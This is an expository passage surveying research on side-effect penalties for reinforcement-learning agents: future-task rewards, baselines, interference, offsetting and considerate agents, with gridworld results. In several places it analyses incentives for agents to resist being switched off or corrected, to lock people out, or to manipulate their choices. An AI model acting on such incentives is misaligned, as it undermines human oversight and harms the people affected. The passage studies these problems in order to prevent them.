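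In the two-state world, the reference agent is in x₁ from the second step onwards and can't return to x₀. The task "reach x₀" is therefore now worth 0 under either policy. The task "reach x₁" is worth 1 to an agent that followed the baseline and 0.99 to an agent that stayed in x₀, because that agent is still one step away. The auxiliary reward per step is 0.005β for the baseline policy and 0.00495β for staying. Beyond the first step, the baseline policy earns 0.495β as before, but staying in x₀ now earns only 0.490β, so the agent no longer has a reason to withhold the food.

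Proposition 2 generalizes this by showing that in every deterministic world, no policy earns more than the baseline policy in the no-reward MDP. The proof compares any policy π with the baseline policy, one step and one task at a time. Suppose an agent following π is n steps from the goal of task i, and the reference agent is n′ steps away. The agent following π earns γ^max(n, n′). Since max(n, n′) is at least n′ and higher powers of γ are smaller, this is at most γ^n′. An agent following the baseline policy is in the same state as the reference agent, so it is also n′ steps away and earns exactly γ^n′.

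So the baseline policy earns at least as much as π on every task at every step. If we weight these amounts by the same probabilities and discounts and add them up, we get W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀).

The proof requires that the acting agent have no influence on the reference agent. This holds because s′ depends only on the starting state, the baseline policy and the number of steps. The proof also requires that a second run of the baseline policy end in the same state as the first. If chance affects the outcome, two runs can end in different states, and the proof fails.

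The proof also assumes that the episode never ends. It gives every step a weight of 1 − γ, but the reward formula gives a terminal state a weight of 1. An agent can therefore gain by ending the episode before the default world loses options. Suppose the average future task is worth 0.8 until the person eats on the second step and 0.4 afterwards, and the agent can reach a terminal state with equally good options on the first step. With γ = 0.99, the agent earns 0.99 × 0.8β = 0.79β after the start by ending the episode at once, and about 0.40β by doing nothing. The agent still has no reason to touch the food, but it has a reason to end the episode early, which counts as an interference incentive under the 2020 definition.

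### The same incentives as relative reachability

The repaired reward looks like a new method, but in a deterministic world it gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. For any two numbers, the smaller one equals the second minus whatever the first falls short of it:

min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)) = Vᵢ(s′) − max(Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s), 0)

Averaged over all goal states, the last term is relative reachability, with the sum divided by the number of states. The term before it depends only on the baseline state, which the agent can't change. It therefore adds the same amount to every policy and doesn't affect the agent's decisions. In the two-state world, staying in x₀ reduces the reachability of x₁ by 0.01. The average loss over the two states is 0.005, which is the difference between 0.495β and 0.490β.

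Under the stepwise baseline, the baseline state includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so the agent could raise the first term. By taking the dish off the belt, it would ensure that later baselines contained a dish, and it would earn more for every task that involves one. This would restore the interference incentive. Another NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues noted that their framework can't represent the stepwise baseline anyway, because the framework requires a baseline policy that does not depend on what the agent does.

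The relative reachability penalty applies at full strength on every step until the episode ends, which gives the agent an extra reason to finish quickly. The future-task reward removes most of this incentive because its weight is only 1 − γ until the end.

Krakovna found the match reassuring. She told AXRP that the 2020 paper was meant to give existing methods a better foundation and did not introduce a new method. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the paper in the Alignment Newsletter, also found it encouraging that a more principled derivation led to similar results.

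The derivation also shows why the comparison has to be made task by task. Empowerment, an older measure from robotics and artificial life, is a single number for how reliably an agent can bring about many different states. Penalizing any fall in empowerment relative to the baseline could miss the loss of some options if the agent gains others. For example, suppose the agent replaces the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, which then falls off the end and breaks. The agent has lost the options that involve a vase and gained the ones that involve sushi, so its empowerment could stay the same. The minimum in the formula prevents the gain from making up for the loss.

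### Five small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reward in five gridworlds. In each one, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal state or collecting a coin. The Sushi gridworld tests for interference. In this version, the shortest path to the goal leaves the dish alone, and pushing it off the belt requires a longer path. In the 2019 version, both paths took the same number of steps.

The other four worlds test for side effects. Vase and Box pose the familiar problems of a vase on the shortest path and a box that can get stuck in a corner. The last two are variants of the puzzle game Sokoban, with two or three boxes and an equal number of coins. The agent has to collect every coin, and it can reach them faster by pushing the boxes to where it can't move them back. Coins disappear when collected, so the agent can't complete the task without doing something irreversible.

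The agents learned by tabular Q-learning and computed the auxiliary reward as they explored, using a sample of ten future tasks at a time. They had no perfect model of what a noop would do, so each agent recorded what happened when it did nothing and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had not tried this yet. Krakovna and colleagues found that this worked about as well as an exact model in these grids. That makes the method more practical than the earlier penalties, which relied on a perfect model. However, an agent that has rarely stood still near a person will have a poor idea of what the person does by default.

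An exact table of values needs an entry for every pair of starting state and goal state, so it ran out of memory on the version of Sokoban with three boxes. The alternative was a universal value function approximator, a neural network that estimates the value of any goal from any starting state. It turns each state into five numbers and combines them into an estimate between 0 and 1. The network was trained on ten goals at a time, drawn from a store of 100 states the agent had encountered.

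For each agent, the researchers chose the highest of eight values of β, between 0.3 and 1,000, that still let it do its task. For the network, this meant earning at least 90 per cent of the full reward. Training lasted 50,000 episodes in most worlds and up to a million in Sokoban. The results are per-episode averages over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents no longer explored. They come from 10 runs with exact values and 50 with the network.

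| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase (side effects) | Box (side effects) | Sokoban, 2 boxes (side effects) | Sokoban, 3 boxes (side effects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
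| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

With exact values, the agent without a baseline pushed the dish off the belt in every episode, even though this delayed its own reward, while the agent with a baseline never did. Nothing else differed between the two agents, so this is strong evidence that the auxiliary reward caused the interference and that the reference agent prevented it.

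The Sushi result is weaker evidence that an agent with a baseline would leave the meal alone in general. The task already favoured the path that avoids the dish, so the agent would pass as long as it had no reason to take the dish. The reversibility agent passed Sushi only because of the same artefact that kept the agent from taking the dish under the unreachability penalty in 2019.

The Box and Sokoban environments show the same weakness of reversibility as the omelette example. The reversibility agent can't restore the starting state after moving the box in either direction or collecting a coin, so it behaves like an agent with no auxiliary reward. The future-task agent pushes the box sideways because many possible goals still require a movable box.

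The network made the agents less reliable, but it cut side effects by about two thirds to nine tenths compared with no auxiliary reward. The baseline made no difference to these figures because nothing in the four side-effect worlds moves unless the agent moves it. The reference agent therefore stays in the starting state, and there are no outside events to filter out.

An average of 0.64 on Sushi could mean that every agent took the dish about two times in three, or that two thirds of the agents learned to always take it. Krakovna and colleagues report a margin of 0.07. If that is a standard error, it is the size to expect from 50 runs in which each agent either always interferes or never does. The margins for Vase and Box fit the same pattern, which would mean that about 6 of the 50 agents broke the vase every time.

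With a baseline, the interference figure for Sushi is 0.05, with a margin of 0.01. The margin would be about 0.03 if each agent either always or never took the dish. The remaining interference therefore probably comes from occasional slips rather than from a few agents that had learned to take the dish.

### When there is also a task

The proof covers only an agent with no task. Daniel Filan pointed out on AXRP that the definition of interference specifies which policy should rank first when there is no task reward, but not how to rank the others. Once a task makes the agent leave the baseline policy, its choice among the other policies depends on that ranking. Krakovna agreed, calling the definition the most precise she had found but not the final answer. She said she had tried, without much success, to define the right incentives for an agent that also has a task.

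The protection can be weak. In the two-state world, following the baseline beats withholding the food by only 0.005β. If withholding the food let the agent finish a task worth 1 one step sooner, the agent would gain about 0.01, and the auxiliary reward would prevent this only if β were above about 2. With the whole-state goals of a larger world, the margin could be wider or narrower, depending on how many states the agent makes harder to reach. The Sushi experiment could not reveal this problem because the quickest route was also the considerate one. A harder test would put the dish on the shortest path to the goal.

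A larger β would help, but it also makes the agent more reluctant to do anything irreversible. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues asked whether an agent would ever cook eggs for breakfast if it might need them for a cake later. It would if the reward for the task were large enough, because the total auxiliary reward over a run cannot exceed β. Krakovna suggested starting with a β high enough that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent begins to act. She acknowledged that this could skip the useful range if the steps were too large, and that a designer would probably have to tune β in simulation first.

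The same reviewer objected that the method needs the best policy for every possible goal, and that a designer who had them would hardly need help writing rewards. The reviewer was right that this takes a lot of computation, which is why the exact version could not handle three boxes. But knowing how to reach every state does not tell an agent which states people want. For example, a robot that knows the quickest way to smash every vase in a house still needs a reason not to smash them. According to the summary of the reviews of Krakovna and colleagues' paper, some reviewers were also concerned about the simple rewards, the deterministic worlds and the use of gridworlds alone, and they agreed to accept the paper after the authors clarified it and promised changes.

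The guarantee also takes the baseline policy as given. Krakovna and colleagues intend this policy to represent what happens by default, which need not be safe or useful, and they leave the choice of policy to later work. Someone must also choose what counts as a state. If a state recorded the position of every air molecule, the agent could almost never return to an earlier one. Krakovna proposed on AXRP describing the world as coarsely as possible while keeping every difference people care about, perhaps by using the concepts an agent forms while learning its tasks. She had not tried to implement this herself, and it would bring human preferences into a measure that was supposed to work without them.

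### Whose future tasks

The main later development of the theory came from Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They model the designer and the agent as players in an assistance game, in which both want the same outcome but only the designer knows what it is. The designer announces the true goal at some random time, with the same probability p at every step. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing

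(1 − p) · (average reward of the current state) + p · (average value of the current state)

where both averages run over all the goals the designer might turn out to have, and the discount factor is (1 − p)γ. The future-task reward without a baseline is roughly the special case in which every possible goal is to reach one particular state. Keeping options open is therefore more than a rule of thumb. It is the best thing an agent can do for a designer who has not yet told it what to do.

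The result also implies that if the designer is equally likely to want the sandwich or not, keeping it in x₀ is the correct choice for the designer. Keeping it is wrong only because it is someone else's lunch, and the game doesn't include that person. The human player can announce a goal but can't otherwise affect the world. The game's solution also has nothing that corresponds to the reference agent. Adding a reference agent protects what other people would have done by default, but gives up some options that the designer might have wanted.

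Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people may try to stop them from correcting it, so that it can keep pursuing its current objective.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP, not the future-task reward, but their experiments also measured the ability to do future tasks. An agent followed its policy for ten steps, learned its true goal and then pursued that goal as well as possible. They drew 1,000 random goals and compared an AUP agent with one trained on the task reward alone. In Options, the level with the box, the AUP agent did better on 780 of the goals. In Damage, where the direct path runs into a pacing human, it did better on only 493, and the median difference was slightly below zero.

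They were unsure why the two levels differed. When they scored the agents on a goal that explicitly penalized bumping into the human, the AUP agent was far ahead. In this grid, then, avoiding the human made a large difference to the score on that goal but little difference to an agent's prospects on a typical random goal. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on random future tasks to protect people, although the test used only one small level with a single human in it.

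More recent work has tended to build on AUP. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from the AUP penalty and uses a single default action instead of a reference agent that runs from the start of the episode. The penalty Tong and colleagues used in 2025 ignores gains, as the future-task reward does, but keeps the stepwise baseline.

All of these measures depend on what the acting agent can do later. Suppose a robot parks a heavy crate in front of a door. The robot can push the crate aside at any time, so it can still do nearly all of its future tasks and loses almost no auxiliary reward. But a person who can't move the crate is shut in. The reference agent doesn't solve this problem, because it is a copy of the robot and can move crates too.

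Balogh (2026) proves a general version of this limitation in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. If neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the recipient of its actions, then changing which outcomes count as harmful doesn't affect what it learns. A future-task agent is similar because its reward depends on whether the food is gone, but not on whether eating it was good or bad for the person.

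Balogh's alternative also takes the future into account, but it considers the recipient's future. In a small simulated world, people ask for water and an agent has two steps to serve them. Sometimes the water is poisoned. If the agent does its own task first, it causes no immediate harm, but it then has too little time to fetch and serve clean water. The measure therefore gives this delay a score of 0.2 out of 1, while replacing the water at once scores 1. To compute such scores, the designer has to specify in advance which outcomes harm a person and how much, a step that the future-task reward was meant to make unnecessary.

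## Where a default policy misjudges who caused a change

The reference agent gives a robot no reason to withhold someone's lunch, because the person also eats the lunch in the default run. This works only if the default run accurately shows what would have happened without the robot. It may not when chance is involved, and doing nothing can be a poor default even when nothing is random. If the default run is wrong, the robot is penalized for what someone else did, or isn't penalized for what it did itself.

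### A visitor who comes one time in ten

Krakovna and colleagues raised the problem of chance events in an appendix to their 2020 paper. In their example, an agent's default is to stay where it is in a room. One time in ten, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should let this happen, but it should not itself break the vase the other nine times.

The paper gives no figures for this case, but they can be calculated from its formula. Suppose there is no discounting, so a future task is worth 1 if both the acting agent and the reference agent can complete it, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the task needs an intact vase. The reference agent runs in a separate simulation, where a visitor comes or stays away independently of the visitor in the acting agent's room. If the acting agent stands still, each vase survives with probability 0.9, so the task's expected value is 0.9 ×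 0.9 = 0.81. If it keeps its visitor out, its own vase is safe, and the expected value rises to 1 × 0.9 = 0.90.

| How chance enters the two runs | Agent lets the person act | Agent blocks the person |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| The same draw in both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Tasks that need a broken vase don't affect the ranking, because an agent with a whole vase can always break it. So with independent draws, the interference incentive returns. The difference of 0.09 is the probability that the visitor breaks the vase in the agent's room but never appears in the reference run. In that case, the agent loses reward for a vase the visitor broke. More generally, if the vase survives by default with probability q, letting the visitor act is worth q² and blocking them is worth q. The gain from blocking is q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5 and zero only when the outcome is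 certain.

If both worlds share the same random draw, the visitor comes in both or in neither. When the visitor comes, the reference agent's vase breaks and the task is worth nothing, whatever the acting agent does. The acting agent therefore gains nothing by blocking the visitor, and with discounting, blocking is slightly worse than standing still, as withholding the food was in the two-state world.

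Krakovna and colleagues suggest changing the definition of interference so that the baseline policy is the best policy for every fixed value of the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events. Fixing the seed makes the world deterministic, so the earlier proof applies again. But they write that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. A designer can rerun a simulator with the same seed, but in the real world, once the agent has kept the person out, nobody can check whether that person would have hit the vase that time. On AXRP, Krakovna called the seed an unsatisfying answer for this reason. Even a simulator reproduces the same visitor only if the agent's actions don't change the order in which the program uses its random numbers.

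*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an argument by Armstrong and Levinstein that would remove the need for the shared draw. ("Impact regularizer" is another name for a side-effect penalty.) They argue that a penalty should compare probabilities rather than single outcomes. The designer would calculate how likely each state is under the agent's actions and under the baseline policy, averaging in both cases over everything the agent doesn't control. In the room with the vase, an agent that stands still matches the baseline exactly, since the vase survives with probability 0.9 either way. Blocking the person raises this probability to 1, and a measure that counts any difference would penalize the change.

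Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation of this idea in 2021. The idea also has a flaw, because averages don't show who did what. If the measure covered only the vase, an agent could keep the person out, smash the vase itself one time in ten and receive no penalty.

Lindner and colleagues prefer probabilities mainly because many real environments are chaotic, meaning that tiny disturbances grow into large differences. In such an environment, almost any action leads to a very different outcome from a noop, so comparing single outcomes penalizes everything the agent might do. A large penalty weight keeps the agent still, while a small one lets it do real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish damage from noise. They point out that better prediction makes this worse, since an agent that can foresee more consequences is penalized for more differences. Describing the world more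 coarsely helps only partly. For example, an agent's movements could eventually change the weather, which shows up even in a coarse description.

### The open door

The stepwise baseline misses some delayed effects even when nothing is random. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to leave the house and go to a store. If the door stays open, the wind blows in and knocks over a vase. The agent can prevent this by taking one extra step to close the door behind it.

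The table counts only the agent's penalty for the vase, which is 1 for each step on which the comparison shows the vase broken when it would otherwise have been whole.

| Baseline | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 1, on opening the door | 1, on opening the door |
| Inaction from the start | 1 on every step after the vase breaks | 0 |

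Without rollouts, the agent isn't penalized for opening the door, because the vase is still whole just afterward. The vase breaks one step later, but this brings no penalty either, because it would also have broken if the agent had stood still outside the open door. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for opening the door, because a simulation in which it then does nothing ends with a broken vase. Closing the door afterward doesn't cancel that penalty, and leaving it open saves a step. If the measure also counts gains, closing the door adds a further penalty, because the broken vase has become the default.

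In the baseline that runs from the start of the episode, the agent stays at home with the door closed, so an agent that leaves the door open keeps being penalized for the vase. On AXRP, Krakovna added that burglars might come in. Under the stepwise baseline, the burglary would then count as something that was going to happen anyway, even though the agent had let the burglars in.

Looking further ahead doesn't solve this. Turner and colleagues compared the rollouts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. In their 2019 revision, Krakovna and colleagues instead took a weighted average over all later steps. With undiscounted reachability, the penalty for a vase that will break in k steps is then γᵏ of the full amount, which for γ = 0.99 is 0.98 for two steps and 0.37 for a hundred. The agent still receives this whole penalty when it opens the door. The recursive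 formula for the average also assumes a deterministic world, so Krakovna and colleagues couldn't test the stepwise baseline on their off-switch level.

The main problem is that rollouts are simulated as if the agent will never act again. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without letting the agent plan its landing, and they suggest simulating the agent's own policy after the action. This works in the door example if the measure counts only losses. A plan that includes closing the door leaves the vase intact and receives no penalty, while a plan that leaves the door open receives a penalty of 1.

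The AI Alignment Forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* derives a similar rule from the example of someone who pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. If the person stopped halfway, the vase would break, but the complete plan does no harm. The rule therefore counts an effect only if it also occurs when the agent carries out its whole plan. Both rules require predicting the agent's own later actions, which is harder than predicting what follows from noops, especially while the agent is still learning.

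None of the five worlds in the 2020 experiments contains a door like this one, so the argument against the stepwise baseline is based on an example worked out on paper. The logic is simple enough that an experiment would probably confirm it.

### When an agent should undo its own work

Closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt are both forms of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues argue that whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task's purpose. The agent should close the door, because it opened it only to get to the store and nobody wanted the wind in the house. It should not put the vase back, because keeping it off the belt is the purpose of the rescue. Neither the stepwise baseline nor the inaction baseline makes this distinction.

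Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, add that the age of a change matters. Undoing a change soon afterwards is often right and seldom does much harm, but undoing it long afterwards can do severe harm because other people may have made decisions that rely on it. If a robot lays a ramp over a doorstep to wheel in a trolley, removing the ramp a minute later is tidying up, but removing it after a year may shut out a wheelchair user who has since taken a job in the building.

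Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps at a time and compares the result with doing nothing over the same steps. It would then have a reason to close the door but no reason to reverse last year's changes. They acknowledge that the penalty would miss harm that appears after this window. The agent might also still put a rescued vase back on the belt within the window, because the comparison doesn't distinguish that from closing the door. They think unwanted offsetting over such a short period may not be too bad, though this depends on what breaks.

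Krakovna and colleagues proposed leaving the distinction to the task reward. As in the better design for the vase test, the agent would receive reward in every state where the task is complete, and the designer could then keep the inaction baseline. They argue that a designer can't list everything an agent should avoid but can reasonably be expected to specify what counts as completing the task. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each step on which the vase is whole and is penalized 0.4 for the difference from the baseline. It gains 0.6 per step by leaving the vase alone and nothing by breaking it.

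Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may be too large in other respects. On AXRP, Filan and Krakovna discussed an agent that builds a nuclear power station, which causes pollution that the agent should clean up. To keep the agent from dismantling the station, the reward must outweigh the penalty for everything that changes in a town once it has electricity. A reward that large could also outweigh the penalty for the pollution, so the agent might build a station that was not worth building.

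Many tasks also have no final state to reward. A cleaning robot may get a small reward for each piece of dirt it removes. An agent that keeps getting rewards after it has finished its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. With γ = 0.99, the agent that gets 0.6 per step for guarding the vase would lose future rewards worth 60 if it were switched off. This seems the most serious of the three objections where people are present, because a reward meant to correct one bad incentive gives the agent a new reason to interfere with people.

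Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph instead, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it causes. The agent would have to leave alone whatever the goal state causes, but could undo the other effects of its actions. This gives the right answer for the door, because being at the store doesn't cause the wind to break the vase. It also prevents an agent that has found a cure for a disease from undoing the patients' longer lives. But it gives the wrong answer for the power station. Running the station causes pollution as well as electricity, so the agent would have to leave both alone. Someone would still have to specify which consequences people want. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to apply the rule to tasks without a goal state.

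### Doing nothing at the wheel

Krakovna and colleagues criticized their own stepwise baseline using the example of a car on a winding road. A noop would crash the car, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it. By the same reasoning, the agent would not be penalized for bruising a passenger's arm.

Measures that also count gains give even stranger results here. Staying on the road leaves the agent with far more options than a crash would, so AUP penalizes it for steering round each bend, but gives no penalty for doing nothing and crashing. The formula divides the steering penalty by the value of doing nothing, which is close to zero if doing nothing wrecks the car, so the penalty becomes enormous.

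Running the baseline from the start of the episode helps if the car is parked then. The default is a parked car with the coffee still in its cup, so spilling the coffee counts as an effect of the agent. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving. The baseline car then crashes near the start, and everything the agent does later is compared with a crashed car.

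Naiff and Goel extend the problem to any task that someone cannot safely interrupt. For example, suppose a robot and a person are carrying a wardrobe downstairs. If the robot did nothing, it would let go, and the wardrobe would fall on the person. Compared with that outcome, banging the person's hand against the wall would incur no penalty.

The natural fix is to choose a better default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a policy of following the road, under which the coffee stays in its cup, but they note that such a policy is hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge to build a safe default. They acknowledge that this can take a long time and isn't always possible, and they think researchers must solve this problem before using these penalties for continuous control.

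The two groups also disagree about what a default should be. Lindner and colleagues say it should be safe. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens anyway, including bad outcomes, because the agent doesn't cause these. Their view fits a robot that is vacuuming the hall while a shelf collapses in the kitchen. It doesn't fit the car, because a driver who lets go of the wheel does cause the crash. Unlike the robot, the driver has other people relying on them to keep acting, and a noop default doesn't reflect this. The same question arises for newer penalties with a fixed default action, such as the one in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

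### People who respond to the agent

People may react to a robot even when it stands still. Lindner and colleagues note that Armstrong and Levinstein's original baseline was a world in which nobody had ever deployed the agent, while later work uses a world in which the agent is present but does nothing (a noop baseline). If a robot stands idle in a hospital corridor and a nurse has to take a longer route around it, the robot receives a penalty for the detour under the original baseline. The noop baseline already includes the detour, so the robot receives no penalty for being in the way.

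People would also react to the robot's inaction. In the comments on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, its author notes that if an agent did nothing, its designers would probably conclude that it didn't work and try another version. The baseline would then include whatever the replacement did.

It is harder to decide who caused a change when someone reacts to what the agent did. In an invented example, a robot moves a vase from a shelf to a table on the first of five steps. On the third step, a person reaches for a newspaper on the table and knocks the vase over. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have stayed on the shelf. If a broken vase counts as a loss of 1, with no discounting, and the measure counts only losses, the baselines give the following results.

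| Baseline | What the robot pays | What could still lower the cost once the vase is on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction from the start | 3, for the third to fifth steps | Putting the vase back, or keeping the person from the newspaper |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 0 | Nothing |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 1, on moving the vase | Nothing |

The inaction baseline gives the robot a good reason to put the vase back, but an equally strong reason to stop the person from reading the newspaper. The problem grows with time. Krakovna said on AXRP that the longer an agent keeps acting, the more the real world differs from the one in which it never acted, until comparing the two hardly seems relevant.

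Turner and colleagues relate the choice of baseline to assumptions about how a world comes to suit its designers' true goals. The inaction baseline is based on the assumption that events bring this about if the agent stays out of the way. The stepwise baseline is based on the assumption that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to the agent, so this baseline gives the agent no reason to resist their reactions.

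The post uses "clinginess" to mean an agent's incentive to stop others from changing things. Its remedy is to compare acting with not acting at every turn and to leave out the effects of what people choose to do. The author admits that an agent could then avoid the penalty by getting a person to do the damage. A person might break a vase because the agent threatened them with a gun, or might simply decide to break it after something the agent did. The author knows of no way to separate these cases without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, and suspects that the trade-off between respecting people's autonomy and holding the agent responsible is fundamental.

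A commenter doubted that an agent penalized for people's reactions would try to hold everyone still, because that would itself be a very large effect. It might instead learn to avoid undue influence. This is plausible as long as people are active in the baseline. The commenter also considered an agent that deflects an asteroid that would otherwise have killed everyone. Nobody is alive in the inaction baseline, so everything people do afterwards departs from it, and the agent has an incentive to undo the rescue.

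Rollouts are a compromise in which the robot is penalized once, in advance, for the reactions it can foresee. This gives it a reason to choose a safer place for the vase but no reason to restrain the person later. However, the robot could also avoid the penalty by locking the person out before it moves the vase. If the measure depends only on the robot's own options, locking the person out adds almost no penalty, as with the crate parked in front of a door.

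The robot's penalty also depends on how well it predicts people. On AXRP, Krakovna discussed an agent that gives a person apricots for breakfast instead of the biscuits they want, because this will lead the person to vote a certain way. She thought that penalizing such remote effects would create odd incentives, but that ignoring them would let an agent use them on purpose. She hoped that requiring agents to act in ways people can understand would help, but she wasn't sure.

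Naiff and Goel would count only effects that are predictable to some degree. Under this rule, the apricots count because the agent chose them for the sake of the vote, but a vote that changed for reasons the agent could not foresee does not count. However, an agent with a poor model of people would be penalized for fewer of the reactions it causes.

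## Rewarding the agent for other agents' future returns

Relative reachability, attainable utility and the future-task reward all depend on what the acting agent can still do, so they don't penalize a robot for using a crate to shut a person in. Alamdari and colleagues instead designed a considerate agent, which earns part of its reward from what other agents can expect to achieve after it has finished. They released a first version of the paper in 2021 and published the final one in 2022 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems.

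They define negative side effects as those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents. By this definition, a robot breaking a vase matters only if somebody is worse off without the vase.

### One cook at a time

Alamdari and colleagues' standard example is a kitchen that several students share. The robot cooks first, and when it reaches a terminal state, the next agent finds the kitchen as the robot left it. The other agents follow fixed policies, and the designer can neither control them nor give them incentives. Alamdari and colleagues chose this set-up because, they argue, an agent in many real settings can't make people cooperate consistently. They wanted a method that works when only one side is considerate.

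The robot doesn't know exactly who will come next or what that person will want to cook, so the designer gives it a finite set of value functions and a probability P(V) for each. Here, V(s) is the total future reward that another agent, rather than the robot, can expect from state s. Two value functions might describe two different students, or two guesses about the same student. The robot needs no list of the others' possible actions, because each value function already accounts for how well they would do.

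The robot earns its ordinary task reward r₁ on every move. On the move that takes it into a terminal state s′, it also earns a term for the others, written here as C(s′):

r(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal

r(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · C(s′), if s′ is terminal

The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the robot's own reward and on the others' returns. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the robot is an ordinary agent that ignores everyone else. The paper gives three versions of C:

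| Version | C(s′) |
|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ P(V) · V(s′), summed over every value function |
| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) among the value functions with P(V) above 0 |
| Negative change only | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), summed over every value function |

Using expected return rewards the robot for helping people as well as for not harming them. The last version uses the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the robot's starting state. The robot therefore loses reward if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been in s₀, but earns nothing extra for leaving them better off.

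Placing the minimum inside the sum can change what the robot does. Suppose the next student is equally likely to want one of two things, and moving a pan would save five steps in one case and add three in the other. The average student saves one step, so the expected-return robot moves the pan if that takes little enough effort. With the minimum inside the sum, the robot gets no credit for the possible saving to offset the possible loss, so it loses 1.5 by moving the pan. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), which extends the method, suggests taking the average first and the minimum afterwards. The robot could then move the pan without losing anything, because the possible gain would make up for the possible loss.

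Even with the minimum inside the sum, a robot can offset harm with benefits within a single value function. Alamdari and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best policy might cause negative side effects and then do "just enough good to counterbalance them". If a robot hides a student's pan and delays the student by two steps, it could avoid any loss of reward by fetching ingredients that save the student two steps. That may be good enough for a pan, but it would be a poor excuse for breaking a keepsake. Whether saved steps can offset a broken keepsake depends on how the designer wrote the student's reward.

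The worst-case version ignores probabilities, so a student with a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning up can determine everything the robot does. If that student's prospects are terrible whatever the robot does, the minimum never changes, and the robot has no reason to avoid harming anyone else. The reversibility reward failed in the same way after a cook had broken the first egg.

### What people can do and what they will do

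A value function is defined for a particular policy, so V measures how well someone will do if they behave as expected, which may be worse than the best they could do. For example, a student who always looks for the pan in the same cupboard may not find it if it is moved to another, even one closer to the stove. Krakovna and colleagues instead assumed that the agent would carry out each future task optimally.

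The companion study *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) separates the two kinds of loss. Its agent computes a plan from an explicit description of the world instead of learning by trial and error. In one example, a robot truck crosses a grid to reach a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain.

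If the truck drives straight to the factory, it makes all three goals unreachable. By cleaning up to three cells on the way, it can block only one goal, leaving the beaver able to reach the tree and the raccoon able to reach the fountain. But the raccoon can no longer take its planned path, so the truck has still spoiled two of the three plans. An animal or person who finds another way is better off than one who can't, but finding it takes effort, and not everyone will manage it.

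### When the future-task reward is a special case

The considerate reward was developed from the future-task reward, and the two are identical under certain conditions. If γ = 1, the future-task reward has a weight of 1 − γ = 0 in non-terminal states, so the agent earns auxiliary reward only at the end, as a considerate agent does.

The remaining differences disappear if α₁ = 1, α₂ = β, and the value functions in the set are the acting agent's own values Vᵢ for the future tasks. P(V) is then the total probability of the tasks that have V as their value function. With these choices, the expected-return version is the future-task reward without a baseline, and in a deterministic world the version with min(V(s′), V(s₀)) is the future-task reward with the starting state as its baseline. So in the undiscounted case, Krakovna and colleagues had in effect studied a considerate agent that expects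 to do the future tasks itself.

The condition γ = 1 is restrictive. Without discounting, a future task has the same value however long the route to its goal, so the future-task agent has no incentive to shorten anyone's route. If γ < 1, the two rewards differ, because the future-task agent receives a small reward at every step for the options it has, while the considerate agent receives nothing for others until it stops.

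### Four meals

The kitchen experiments compare three agents. The first has no auxiliary reward. The second, the considerate agent, uses the expected-return version with both caring coefficients set to 1. The third, called the self-successor agent in the table, uses the same formula, but its value functions measure how well the acting agent itself would do at the next agent's task. Alamdari and colleagues based this agent on the future-task reward.

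Every action gives a reward of −1, so an agent's return is minus the number of steps it takes. The results are step differences, meaning the number of steps each agent took minus the number it would have needed from the initial state without considering anyone else. A negative difference means that the agent took fewer steps, and ∞ means that it could not do its task.

| Agent that cooks first | Salad: first, next | Peanut: first, next | Salt: first, next | Cookies: first, next |
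|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
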